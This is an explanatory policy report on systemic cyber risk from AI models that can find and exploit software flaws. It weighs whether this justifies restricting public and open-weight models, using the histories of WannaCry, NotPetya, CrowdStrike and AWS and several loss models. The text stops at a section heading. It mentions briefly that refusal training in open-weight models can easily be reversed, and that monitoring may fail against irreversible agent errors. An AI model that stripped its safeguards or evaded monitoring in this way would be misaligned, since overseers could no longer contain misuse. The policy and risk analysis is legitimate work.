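# Systemic cyber risk from autonomous offensive AI, and whether it justifies restricting public models

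## What systemic cyber risk means and what is at issue with public models

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that one cyber event harms many organisations at once, or spreads from one to the next, faster than they can recover. The worry predates today's AI, but it has grown because AI systems can now find software flaws and break into test networks with little human help, and because anyone can download some of the capable ones. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, wrote to G20 finance ministers. According to the FSB's (2026) summary of the letter, he told them that the most immediate concern about advanced AI is its possible effect on cyber risk, and that governments should support the safe and responsible release of models. People disagree about whether that support should extend to restricting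 the models available to the public.

Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, found no widely accepted definition of "systemic" and traced the disagreement to what each party has to protect. The US cybersecurity agency CISA looks for risks to national and economic security. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system, looks for incidents in finance that could damage the wider economy. Many insurers call a risk systemic when they cannot insure it. The same event can therefore be systemic under one definition but not another. In 2021 a cyberattack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut down fuel lines serving the US East Coast. CISA might well count that as systemic, while an insurer might not, since most of the losses fell on people downstream who probably had no cover.

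The simplest of these definitions, from the insurer AIG in 2017, is events "capable of impacting many companies at the same time". It leaves out how long the disruption lasts. An hour offline would briefly disrupt a hundred companies, but after a month offline some may never reopen.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets people do what they should not be able to do. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if a customer can open other customers' invoices. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of the flaw, such as a short program that copies every invoice on the shop's site. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and an AI model can be much better at one than the other. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance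 of AI (GovAI), notes that leading models were good at finding flaws but still weak at writing exploits in 2025, and that they became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026.

A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability. Attackers can exploit the flaw on a machine until someone writes the patch and the machine's owner installs it. In late 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small utility used inside many other programs. Forscey and colleagues recount that volunteer programmers took two weeks to release a patch, that hacking had begun by then, and that the programmers had to release two more patches afterward.

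A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet. Careful users are as exposed to it as careless ones, much as every owner of one make of car would be if thieves learned to open it before the manufacturer knew the locks were faulty.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. Many early worms spread by email. When someone opened the attachment, the worm sent itself to everyone in that person's address book. Other worms spread without the victim doing anything. Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. A program can be both, as WannaCry was in 2017, because "worm" describes how a program spreads and "ransomware" describes what it does once it arrives.

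An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it plan and carry out many steps by itself. To arrange a trip, for example, an agent might compare trains, fill in the booking form and add the dates to a calendar. With different tools, it can work through the stages of a computer intrusion. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes frontier models, the most advanced ones, as able to find critical vulnerabilities, develop effective exploits and run increasingly complex multi-step operations. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) uses "autonomous" to mean that people can build agents into a pipeline that then runs without human intervention. In this sense of the word, a person still builds the pipeline and chooses the target.

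### From one victim to many

Most breaches harm one organisation, though the losses can be large. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite an estimate that the median annual loss has risen from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years, and that the costliest tenth of events in 2024 averaged more than $28 million. But cost alone does not make an event systemic. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* uses an insurance industry test that counts an event as a catastrophe only if it affects a significant number of victims and causes a large loss. The breach of the credit agency Equifax was extremely costly but does not meet this test. WannaCry does, as does the accidental failure of CrowdStrike's security software in 2024.

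Financial regulators have long been able to treat cyber incidents as local problems because, according to the ESRB, the stability of the system relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Those conditions can stop holding in three ways.

**Shared software.** When many organisations run the same program, one flaw exposes all of them. Forscey and colleagues use "contagion" to describe identical copies of a component failing together or in quick succession, even when the victims don't depend on one another. In 2021 a criminal group used a zero-day in an IT management tool made by Kaseya to infect between 800 and 1,500 businesses in one attack. Lee, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured cyber vulnerability across the financial system and the firms that serve it, and attributed it to a small set of the largest firms, with Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple among the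 main contributors. AI seems most likely to matter here. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), attributes the danger more to scale than to new kinds of attack. If AI speeds up the search for flaws, attackers are more likely to find the same weakness in many institutions and exploit it within a short time.

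**Dependence.** One organisation's failure can stop others that rely on it, even if no malicious code ever reaches them. Forscey and colleagues call this a chain reaction. In the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, for example, an attack on one company's computers left drivers short of fuel. The failure of a digital supplier can have the same effect. Pain and Romanosky report that intrusions through outside technology companies caused 23.3% of cyber incidents in 2024, up from 10.9% in 2020, but those figures measure how attackers got in, not how far the damage spread. Contagion and chain reaction can also combine, when a shared flaw disables several critical suppliers and their failures disrupt the customers who rely on them.

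**Overwhelmed recovery.** How quickly an organisation recovers from an attack depends on its backups and on the people who investigate the intrusion, remove the attacker and rebuild the systems. Organisations without such a team hire one from a specialist firm, which works as long as too many do not need help at once. A commentary in Fortune (2022) described responders as already outnumbered. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) lists independent failures as a source of systemic risk, alongside cascades and common causes. A shortage of responders could be one way this happens, because victims of unrelated attacks compete for the same people. The ESRB expects a similar strain earlier in the process, with so many critical vulnerabilities arriving at once that institutions must leave some open while they deal with others.

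The evidence for this last route is weaker than for the other two, because the commentary is one practitioner's view and the overload the ESRB describes is a forecast. Regulators are planning for it anyway. Bailey's letter, quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2026), tells firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed.

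All three routes have precedents or near-precedents, but the damage so far has been limited. In 2022, Forscey and colleagues judged that no cyber event had come close to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Open-weight models, closed models and what "public" means

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and change these models. If a model is closed, the developer keeps its weights private, and customers send requests to the developer's service and receive answers.

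People often use "public model" to mean an open-weight model, but sometimes they mean any model that an ordinary person can use, including closed models on general sale. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, is public in both senses. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sells through its own service, is public only in the wider sense. Claude Mythos Preview was public in neither sense when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability and gave access to selected organisations. This is a form of staged release, in which vetted users such as defenders get a model before everyone else.

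The distinction matters because it affects what a developer can do after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the difference. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way round them and, if necessary, withdraw the model. These measures all depend on requests passing through the developer's machines. Once the weights are published, people run copies on private computers, where the developer cannot see what they do. They can also share those copies, so deleting the original download changes little. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy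 paper that looks for a path between full openness and full closure, says that open-weight models "cannot be contained" once released.

A developer can partly correct a mistake with a closed model by tightening access after release, but a mistake with an open-weight model is permanent. Any restriction on open weights therefore has to come before release, when people know least about what the model will do in the world.

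The same openness makes these models useful. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to a supplier. A company can adapt one to a narrow task and build on it, knowing that nobody will alter or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, needs access to the weights. Tech Policy Press adds that openness helps competition, because small firms can build products on a model they do not have to rent. The same article reports that the US government's pre-release risk review leaves out open-weight models, apparently including the Chinese ones that many American companies use. AISI put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the most advanced closed ones in cyber ability.

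### The argument for restriction as five claims

The case for restricting public models is easier to test when its parts are separate. It needs all of these to be true:

1. AI can carry out serious attacks.
2. Public models have that ability or will soon have it.
3. Attackers will use it at scale.
4. Defence and recovery will not keep up.
5. Restricting public models would reduce the harm by more than it costs.

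Different evidence bears on each. Tests on simulated networks can show what a model can do, and comparing open-weight with closed models shows how soon that ability becomes available to everyone, but no laboratory test can show whether people will want to use it. Forscey and colleagues observed in 2022 that most adversaries had shown no intent to cause systemic harm, and warned that motives can shift quickly. Halstead and Righetti are less reassured, because they think many actors would launch destructive worms if they could and are held back by lack of skill. They estimate capability, willingness and damage separately in their risk model, because a high figure for one cannot make up for a figure near zero for another.

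Whether the fourth claim, about defence, is true depends partly on timing. Yong points out that the same abilities also speed up the discovery of flaws, the detection of threats and the response to incidents. The ESRB expects attackers to hold a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders probably to gain more in the long run. If that is right, the claim is true for a period of unknown length and false afterwards, and a restriction would need to cover only that period. According to BIS's *A Mythos moment?* (2026), the outcome depends on who has access to the most advanced tools, the computing power to run them and economic incentives. Of these, a restriction on release most directly affects access.

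A person can accept the first four claims and reject the fifth. Someone might expect AI-driven attacks to outrun defenders and still oppose a restriction, on the grounds that determined attackers would get a capable model elsewhere while honest users went without. This objection depends on marginal risk, the extra harm a release causes beyond what attackers could already do. Adrian and colleagues hold a milder position of this kind. They regard the danger as a core financial stability issue and argue that governance "cannot rely only on limiting access to a narrow set of tools". Typical answers from the experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed put the risk from worms at roughly the same size, but respondents disagreed about how much different release policies would reduce it.

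Even a precise estimate of the harm would not settle the fifth claim. Halstead and Righetti say of their own work that a risk model can help people estimate how risky a capability might be, but not decide whether that risk is acceptable. Current thresholds differ widely. SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, defines catastrophe by $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. The answer also depends on the restriction proposed. A delay of a few months while defenders patch their systems is a much smaller burden than a permanent ban on publishing model weights, and a rule in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs.

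## What past worms and mass outages show

Past events are the only direct measurements of how much harm one spreading attack, or one shared failure, can do. Large events are rare, and most published damage figures are unreliable.

### Worms by individuals, 1998 to 2005

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher on cyber insurance, collected 21 events since 1998 that hit a significant number of companies and that a public source estimated to cost more than $800 million. Seventeen were worms, and thirteen of those date from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti worked out what each worm did and, where they could, who released it. The table gives a selection.

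| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Released by | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | about 100,000 | an individual | clogged networks |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | about 50 million | an individual | corrupted documents |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | at least 75,000 | probably an individual | clogged networks |
| Sasser | 2004 | 500,000 to 1 million | an individual | clogged networks |
| Conficker | 2008 | about 10 million | a criminal group | hijacked machines, then hardly used them |
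| WannaCry | 2017 | about 230,000 | North Korea | encrypted files |
| NotPetya | 2017 | about 670,000 | Russia | made whole disks unreadable |

Early worms took little skill or time to write. Calleja and colleagues (2018) estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks. Its author apparently wanted to prove his ability, and the authorities suspected that Sasser's author had the same motive. Halstead and Righetti confidently attribute three of the thirteen early worms to individuals, and tentatively attribute five more. A group of Indian hackers wrote another to attack Pakistani websites, and nobody has established who wrote the other four.

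Only two of the thirteen, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, damaged files. The others did most of their harm by flooding networks with traffic or switching off security software, and that is easier to recover from than damaged files. Several used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. SQL Slammer reached 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes, six months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

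Microsoft changed its practices because of these worms. In 2003 it began releasing patches on a regular schedule and introduced a filter for email, the route most early worms had taken. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with current software rose from 5% to 90%. The effort needed to write malicious software also grew, from an average of about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018, Calleja and colleagues estimated. For the years after 2004, Johansmeyer's list has two worms by criminal groups, in 2007 and 2008, and the two state worms of 2017.

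Part of that decline may come from how the list was compiled, since it includes a worm only if somebody claimed a very large loss. Many of the biggest early claims came from one security firm, Mi2g, which kept its model secret and which critics thought had a commercial reason to alarm people. Its figures imply that damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise. Halstead and Righetti see no reason why such exaggeration should have changed over time. But if Mi2g inflated its figures in 2003, it could have put worms on the list for which nobody would have estimated such large losses ten years later. The infection counts are better evidence for the decline because they don't depend on anybody's estimate of cost.

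The dollar figures for the early worms are close to useless. Witnesses and sources at one congressional hearing in 2003 put the cost of the SoBig worm at anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion, and Johansmeyer's list puts it at $65 billion. He deliberately uses the highest figure to show that cyber losses are still smaller than many people argue. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high.

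### The Shadow Brokers leak

By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Its analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. The agency then used EternalBlue for at least five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the group published the tools. WannaCry, which struck on 12 May, and NotPetya, which struck on 27 June, both used EternalBlue.

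Halstead and Righetti call this an "unusual natural experiment", meaning that events changed one condition and left the rest roughly as they were, much as a researcher would do on purpose. The leak suddenly made a scarce means of spreading freely available. No major worm had appeared since 2008, and then two appeared within eleven weeks. Security researchers had already found an early version of WannaCry in February 2017, but it had no means of spreading until the leak supplied one.

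Amateurs and criminals could also use the leaked tools, but none are known to have made anything as damaging. The nearest case is EternalRocks, a worm by an unknown author that appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the NSA's tools but did nothing destructive, and its author withdrew it within weeks, after press attention. A ready-made exploit was apparently not enough for less skilled attackers to cause that much damage, at least in the few months before most machines had the patch.

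The experiment had two flaws. First, Russian hackers had begun work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the stolen tools by February, two months before everyone else. Second, it is unclear whether the leak gave either state something it could not have made. Both may have had comparable exploits but saved them for espionage, and used the leaked ones because those would soon be useless anyway. Halstead and Righetti leave this question open, but argue that powerful exploits were scarce even for states either way. This is part of their case that such exploits are the main bottleneck for destructive worms.

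### WannaCry

WannaCry began on the morning of 12 May 2017. The ransomware, apparently meant to raise money for North Korea, spread without anyone clicking on anything and infected some 230,000 machines within about seven hours. That evening a security researcher registered a web address he had found in the code. WannaCry tried to connect to this address before encrypting a machine and stopped if it got an answer, so the registration worked as a kill switch. Encryption continued only in scattered cases, such as where a firewall kept machines from reaching the address.

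The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) is the fullest record of one victim, the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The WannaCry worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts were not locked out but reported disruption. Some of these had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and two were still doing so on 16 May. The disruption lasted a week, and no NHS body is known to have paid the ransom.

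NHS trusts had been warned repeatedly before WannaCry. The government told them in 2014 to plan their move away from old software, and in March and April 2017 NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent critical alerts telling them to install the patch. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None passed, and it had no power to make them improve. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for them. *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes Amyas Morse, then head of the audit office, calling WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic good practice would have prevented.

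Luck also limited the damage. The worm struck on a Friday, when most doctors' practices were about to close for the weekend, so staff had two days to prepare for Monday. NHS England believes the north, the Midlands and the east suffered most because the worm reached them before the researcher found the kill switch.

### NotPetya

Six weeks later, hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through a corrupted update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could have decrypted the files, and the attackers had not kept track of the keys. In February 2018 the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia, which was unusual at the time (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

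The target was Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred. A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair. The worm spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, and its victims included Russian companies. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from a US programme on the security of industrial systems, reports that the worm affected at least 65 countries.

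NotPetya's best-known victim is Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to a case study by Columbia SIPA (2022). Terminals in New York and New Jersey switched to paper. The Cipher Brief reports that NotPetya corrupted about 150 of the servers that check who may log in to Maersk's network, and that Maersk had no backups of them. The company found one intact copy in an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline just before the attack. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It handled most of its business manually in the meantime, and its volume fell by only 20%.

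Others took longer. At TNT, FedEx's European delivery business, staff were still doing part of the work by hand six weeks later. The drug company Merck could not fill orders for some of its vaccines.

NotPetya had no kill switch. It spread within the networks it had entered but not between unconnected ones, so it reached only organisations with some link to the Ukrainian software, and they rebuilt. Patching gave less protection against NotPetya than against WannaCry. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) point out in *Pirates without Borders* that NotPetya could enter through one unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to get into patched ones. They add that many firms put off updates for fear of breaking other software.

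### Where the damage figures come from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, which CyOTE also gives. It matches an estimate by Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, who published no calculation. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature for an estimate with a stated method and found one, by Crosignani and colleagues.

Crosignani and colleagues added up the costs reported by eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. These ranged from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at Merck, and totaled $1.8 billion. They then compared the profits of companies that bought from those eight with the profits of similar companies, in the same industry and country, whose suppliers NotPetya had not hit. They conservatively estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the direct victims.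 Together, the losses come to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion today.

The total could be too high, because competitors may have gained some of the sales that companies such as Merck and Maersk lost, and other sales were only delayed. The German company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of its sales slipped into the next quarter. The total could also be too low, because Crosignani and colleagues left out every company in Ukraine and Russia, along with government agencies, hospitals and other victims without public accounts. When Halstead and Righetti add a rough allowance for Ukraine, they get about $17 billion. They also made a separate estimate from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost 0.5% of GDP. They divided that loss by the number of infections in Ukraine, scaled the cost per machine to the income of each affected country, and got $2.6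 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police described such calculations at the time as "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti settle on a figure in the region of $10 billion, which seems fair as a rough estimate.

The range for WannaCry, $1 billion to $4 billion, is weaker still, because its upper end depends on the NotPetya estimate. NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine. WannaCry did less damage to each machine, so Halstead and Righetti use $17,000 as an upper limit and multiply it by 230,000 infections to get $4 billion. But the $17,000 depends on how many machines NotPetya infected, and that number comes from one anonymous security expert in Ukraine, who extrapolated from what he had seen at several large companies.

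They estimated the lower end by scaling up from losses at NHS hospitals, and they say they have little confidence in the result. The audit office found that the health department did not know what the disruption had cost. Two later estimates put it at £5.9 million and £92 million. If losses elsewhere were in proportion, they would imply global losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion, but the NHS was one of the most prominent victims and probably a poor guide to the average.

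Even by the low estimates, these two attacks were unusually costly. In 2020 CISA reviewed cost estimates for other large incidents, and the highest was $760 million, for the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

### Failures without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike's program runs deep inside the operating system to watch for intruders, so the bad file made computers crash, restart and crash again. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That was about 37 times as many as WannaCry had infected.

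CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days and put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, a firm that measures outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. By 29 July CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again. The loss was of the same order as those of 2017, although there was no attack and nothing copied itself from machine to machine. The damage was this widespread because many large organisations ran the same program and took its updates at the same moment.

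A comparable failure followed on 20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Banks, messaging apps and government websites went down in several countries because they relied on Amazon services that needed the database. Full recovery took about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured loss at between $38 million and $581 million.

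The lesson of WannaCry was to install updates quickly and everywhere, because slow patching leaves known flaws open. But automatic updates can also deliver a supplier's mistake, or malware planted by an intruder in the supplier's systems, to every customer at once. CrowdStrike's fault spread as far as it did because customers received the update automatically, and NotPetya had also entered Ukraine through an update.

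### How far the cases can be stretched

A sceptic could accept all of these figures and still not worry much. Ten billion dollars is about 0.01% of world output in 2017. Ukraine may have lost 0.5% of a year's output, but it was the target of a military intelligence service. The NHS in England lost at most about 0.1% of its annual budget. Most victims were working again within days or weeks. Crosignani and colleagues found that the damage spread to direct customers of the companies hit, but that these customers drew on savings and bank credit and maintained their investment and employment. The study found no significant losses among the suppliers of the companies hit, or among their customers' own customers.

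This is a fair description of what has happened so far, but it relies on averages. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Dollar totals also give little weight to Ukraine, where incomes were a small fraction of those in the other affected countries. They give no weight to patients whose ambulances were diverted to other hospitals, and the NHS never counted those patients. Some of the quick recovery was also luck, since Maersk's ten-day recovery depended on a power cut in Ghana.

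The record provides very little evidence of how often to expect such an event. WannaCry and NotPetya came 46 days apart and used the same stolen exploit, so they are closer to one observation than to two. Calculating an annual rate from two attacks since 2008 would treat a single theft as a recurring event. Two cases also don't show how bad the worst case would be, so the larger estimates come from models.

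Changes to Windows since 2017 have also made a repeat of that year's attacks harder. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and Halstead and Righetti think an attacker today would probably have to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. Those changes would have made no difference to the failures of 2024 and 2025, which began inside a security product and a cloud service that customers had good reason to trust.

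## What models of large losses estimate

Nobody has observed a cyber event that cost $100 billion, so every figure of that size comes from a calculation. In most of these calculations, an analyst estimates how many machines or companies an attack would reach, multiplies by what each would lose, and adds the losses of others who depend on them. The analyst can then change one part at a time to see which assumptions matter most. This method can't determine how likely the event is. The probability has to be estimated separately, and some of the best-known loss estimates don't include one.

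### Extending WannaCry's growth

Halstead and Righetti begin with WannaCry. When the kill switch took effect, about seven hours into the attack, the worm had infected some 230,000 machines, and the number was doubling about every 1.2 hours. They calculated that if nothing had slowed the worm, it would have infected 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2) machines after t more hours. The ceiling is about 400 million, the number of computers then running Windows 8 or earlier, assuming none had the patch.

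| Extra hours | Machines infected | Implied damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |

The damage column assumes a loss of nearly $9,000 per infected machine. The worm infects the last remaining machine during the thirteenth hour, bringing total damage to about $3.5 trillion, more than 4% of world output in 2017.

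Halstead and Righetti think these totals are much too high. A worm can't keep doubling, because more and more of its attempts reach machines it has already infected. Once it has infected half of the vulnerable machines, about half of its attempts achieve nothing. The number of infected machines rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off in an S-curve, as in an epidemic.

With the simplest S-curve and the same starting numbers, the worm still reaches about 22 million machines after eight more hours, barely fewer than with constant doubling, and 200 million after about thirteen. The slowdown matters mainly because it gives people more time to disconnect or patch their machines. Halstead and Righetti think this response makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. But in their table, damage passes $200 billion when the worm has only about 6% of the vulnerable machines, long before the S-curve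 slows the spread much. Whether damage stays below that figure therefore depends almost entirely on how many owners would have acted within eight hours, and they have no measurement of that.

Halstead and Righetti also object that damage does not rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to stop work once a tenth of its machines are infected, so infecting the rest adds less damage. Technicians who have worked out how to clean one machine can use the same method on the next. Their "subjective guess" is that this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible. A shortage of technicians would have the opposite effect.

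One rough check on the table comes from the security firm Kryptos Logic, which estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. At $9,000 each, 15 million infections would cost about $135 billion, but the count includes some machines more than once.

### Other routes to a total

Halstead and Righetti also extrapolated from NotPetya's damage in Ukraine in two ways, and compared the results with three insurance scenarios. The scenarios come from *Bashe attack* (2019) by CyRiM, a cyber insurance research project led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies did the modelling, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London was a partner.

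| Method | Estimate | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling of WannaCry | $6 billion to almost $4 trillion | how many hours pass before the spread stops |
| Ukraine's loss applied to the world | $408 billion | every country loses 0.5% of its output |
| Replacing destroyed machines | $25 billion | 5% of the world's 2 billion computers need replacing, at $500 each |
| Bashe, mildest version (S1) | $85 billion | malware works on 43% of devices and infects 250,000 companies |
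| Bashe, middle version (S2) | $159 billion | malware works on 97% of devices and infects 501,000 companies |
| Bashe, extreme version (X1) | $193 billion | as in the middle version, but with 613,000 companies infected and backups deleted |

The $408 billion estimate is only as reliable as the Ukrainian finance minister's figure for NotPetya's damage, which nobody can verify. It also depends on the assumption that a worm could hit every economy as hard as NotPetya hit its target, Ukraine. The $25 billion estimate is too low because it leaves out all lost business. It also seems to contain an error, since 5% of 2 billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion at $500 each.

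The Cambridge researchers calculated their totals by adding up estimated losses at individual companies. In their scenario, ransomware arrives by email and spreads through a company's network. They estimated what share of companies it would infect, how far it would spread inside each one, and how many days of revenue the company would lose, up to 30. The rates came from past ransomware attacks and expert opinion. In the mildest version, the ransomware infects between 1% and 9% of companies, depending on their size and sector. Of the $59 billion in direct losses, $50 billion is lost output and sales, $8 billion is clean-up and $1 billion is ransoms.

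Large companies dominate the estimated loss because each has more than 1,500 times the daily revenue of a small one in the model. The United States therefore bears more than half of the loss in the mildest version, although Europe has more infected companies. The middle version has twice as many infected companies as the mildest and nearly twice the loss.

In the extreme version, the malware also deletes backups, which should make recovery far harder. Yet the average loss per infected company is about $317,000 in the middle version and $315,000 in the extreme one, so the whole increase in total losses comes from infecting more companies. It seems likelier that the model misses most of the value of backups than that they are worth less than people suppose, given how much Maersk's recovery depended on one surviving copy in Ghana.

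Halstead and Righetti note that in all three Bashe scenarios, only tens of millions of the world's 2 billion computers become infected, and the loss per infected machine is about $2,700. They estimate that WannaCry's loss per machine was $4,000 to $17,000. At $2,700 a machine, WannaCry's damage after eight extra hours would be about $65 billion instead of $210 billion.

The scenarios may also be too mild in some respects. The Cambridge researchers assumed that the malware would seldom infect more than 40% of a company's machines, but in 2017 some victims of WannaCry and NotPetya lost 90% of theirs. A worm that spreads without anyone opening an email might reach more companies.

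Halstead and Righetti judged that the worst plausible versions of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion, about ten times as much as NotPetya. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion because Windows is now better protected. This range is their own judgment, as they did not ask the experts in their survey about damage. It seems reasonable as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the adjustments that bring the total down to $100 billion are guesses, and two of the three Bashe totals are well above that figure.

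### Losses that spread through dependence

The estimates so far start with infected machines. Losses at companies that depend on the victims are harder to estimate and can be larger. The Cambridge researchers used world trade tables to estimate how much a loss in each sector would cost other sectors. In the mildest Bashe scenario, these indirect losses add $26 billion to the $59 billion of direct losses, or 44 cents for every dollar.

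Crosignani and colleagues' study of NotPetya, by contrast, found that customers lost about four dollars for every dollar that the direct victims lost. The same ratio would raise the mildest Bashe total from $85 billion to almost $300 billion. That is probably too high, because many customers would already be direct victims in an attack on 250,000 companies, and because the NotPetya study included companies such as Maersk that an unusual number of others rely on. Even so, the assumed ratio could change the total by more than the difference between the mildest and the extreme scenario.

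The largest published estimates concern services that almost everyone uses. Lloyd's (2023), again working with the Cambridge centre, modelled an attack on a major financial payments system and estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion in GDP over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Because it is a multi-year GDP figure, it isn't directly comparable with the Bashe totals.

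Lloyd's also assigned each version a probability over the next five years: 3.32% for the mildest, 0.50% for the middle one and 0.12% for the most extreme. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion. The $3.5 trillion is what the attack would cost if it happened, and Lloyd's three probabilities add up to about a 4% chance that it will.

Even these probabilities are ambiguous. Lloyd's calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, but a 3.32% chance over five years corresponds to about one in 150 years. If 3.32% is the chance in one year, the chance over five years is more than 15%, and the expected loss is nearly five times as large. Lloyd's says only that the figures reflect "several risk factors". The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the British government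 also studied attacks on the financial system and found a catastrophic one unlikely.

A newer paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), studies financial firms whose AI agents all run on one underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own.

Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of a serious error by its agent. If the errors are independent, about ten firms are hit in a typical year, and the other 990 can absorb the damage. If every error instead comes from a flaw in a model they all share, no firm is hit in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 are hit together in the remaining year. The average is ten firms a year in both cases, but adding more firms makes the share hit each year steadier only if the errors are independent.

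Nagaraj and Lee add contagion to this common shock. Agents that exchange information or act on each other's output can pass on a fault. The fault dies out if each faulty agent affects fewer than one other on average, but it can spread through much of the system if the average is above one. Keeping agents separate, or using different kinds so that one exploit does not work on all of them, reduces contagion but doesn't remove the risk from a shared model if most agents still depend on it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue for limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur. They also find that firms left to themselves would spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to others.

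The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it can't be used to estimate how large such a loss would be. One of its main conclusions is that monitoring can't substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, but this follows partly from the assumption that reviewers can't stop the harmful action in time. Its account of the common shock is more persuasive, because the 2024 CrowdStrike failure was a shock of this kind, though it didn't involve AI.

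### Attacks that might outpace repair

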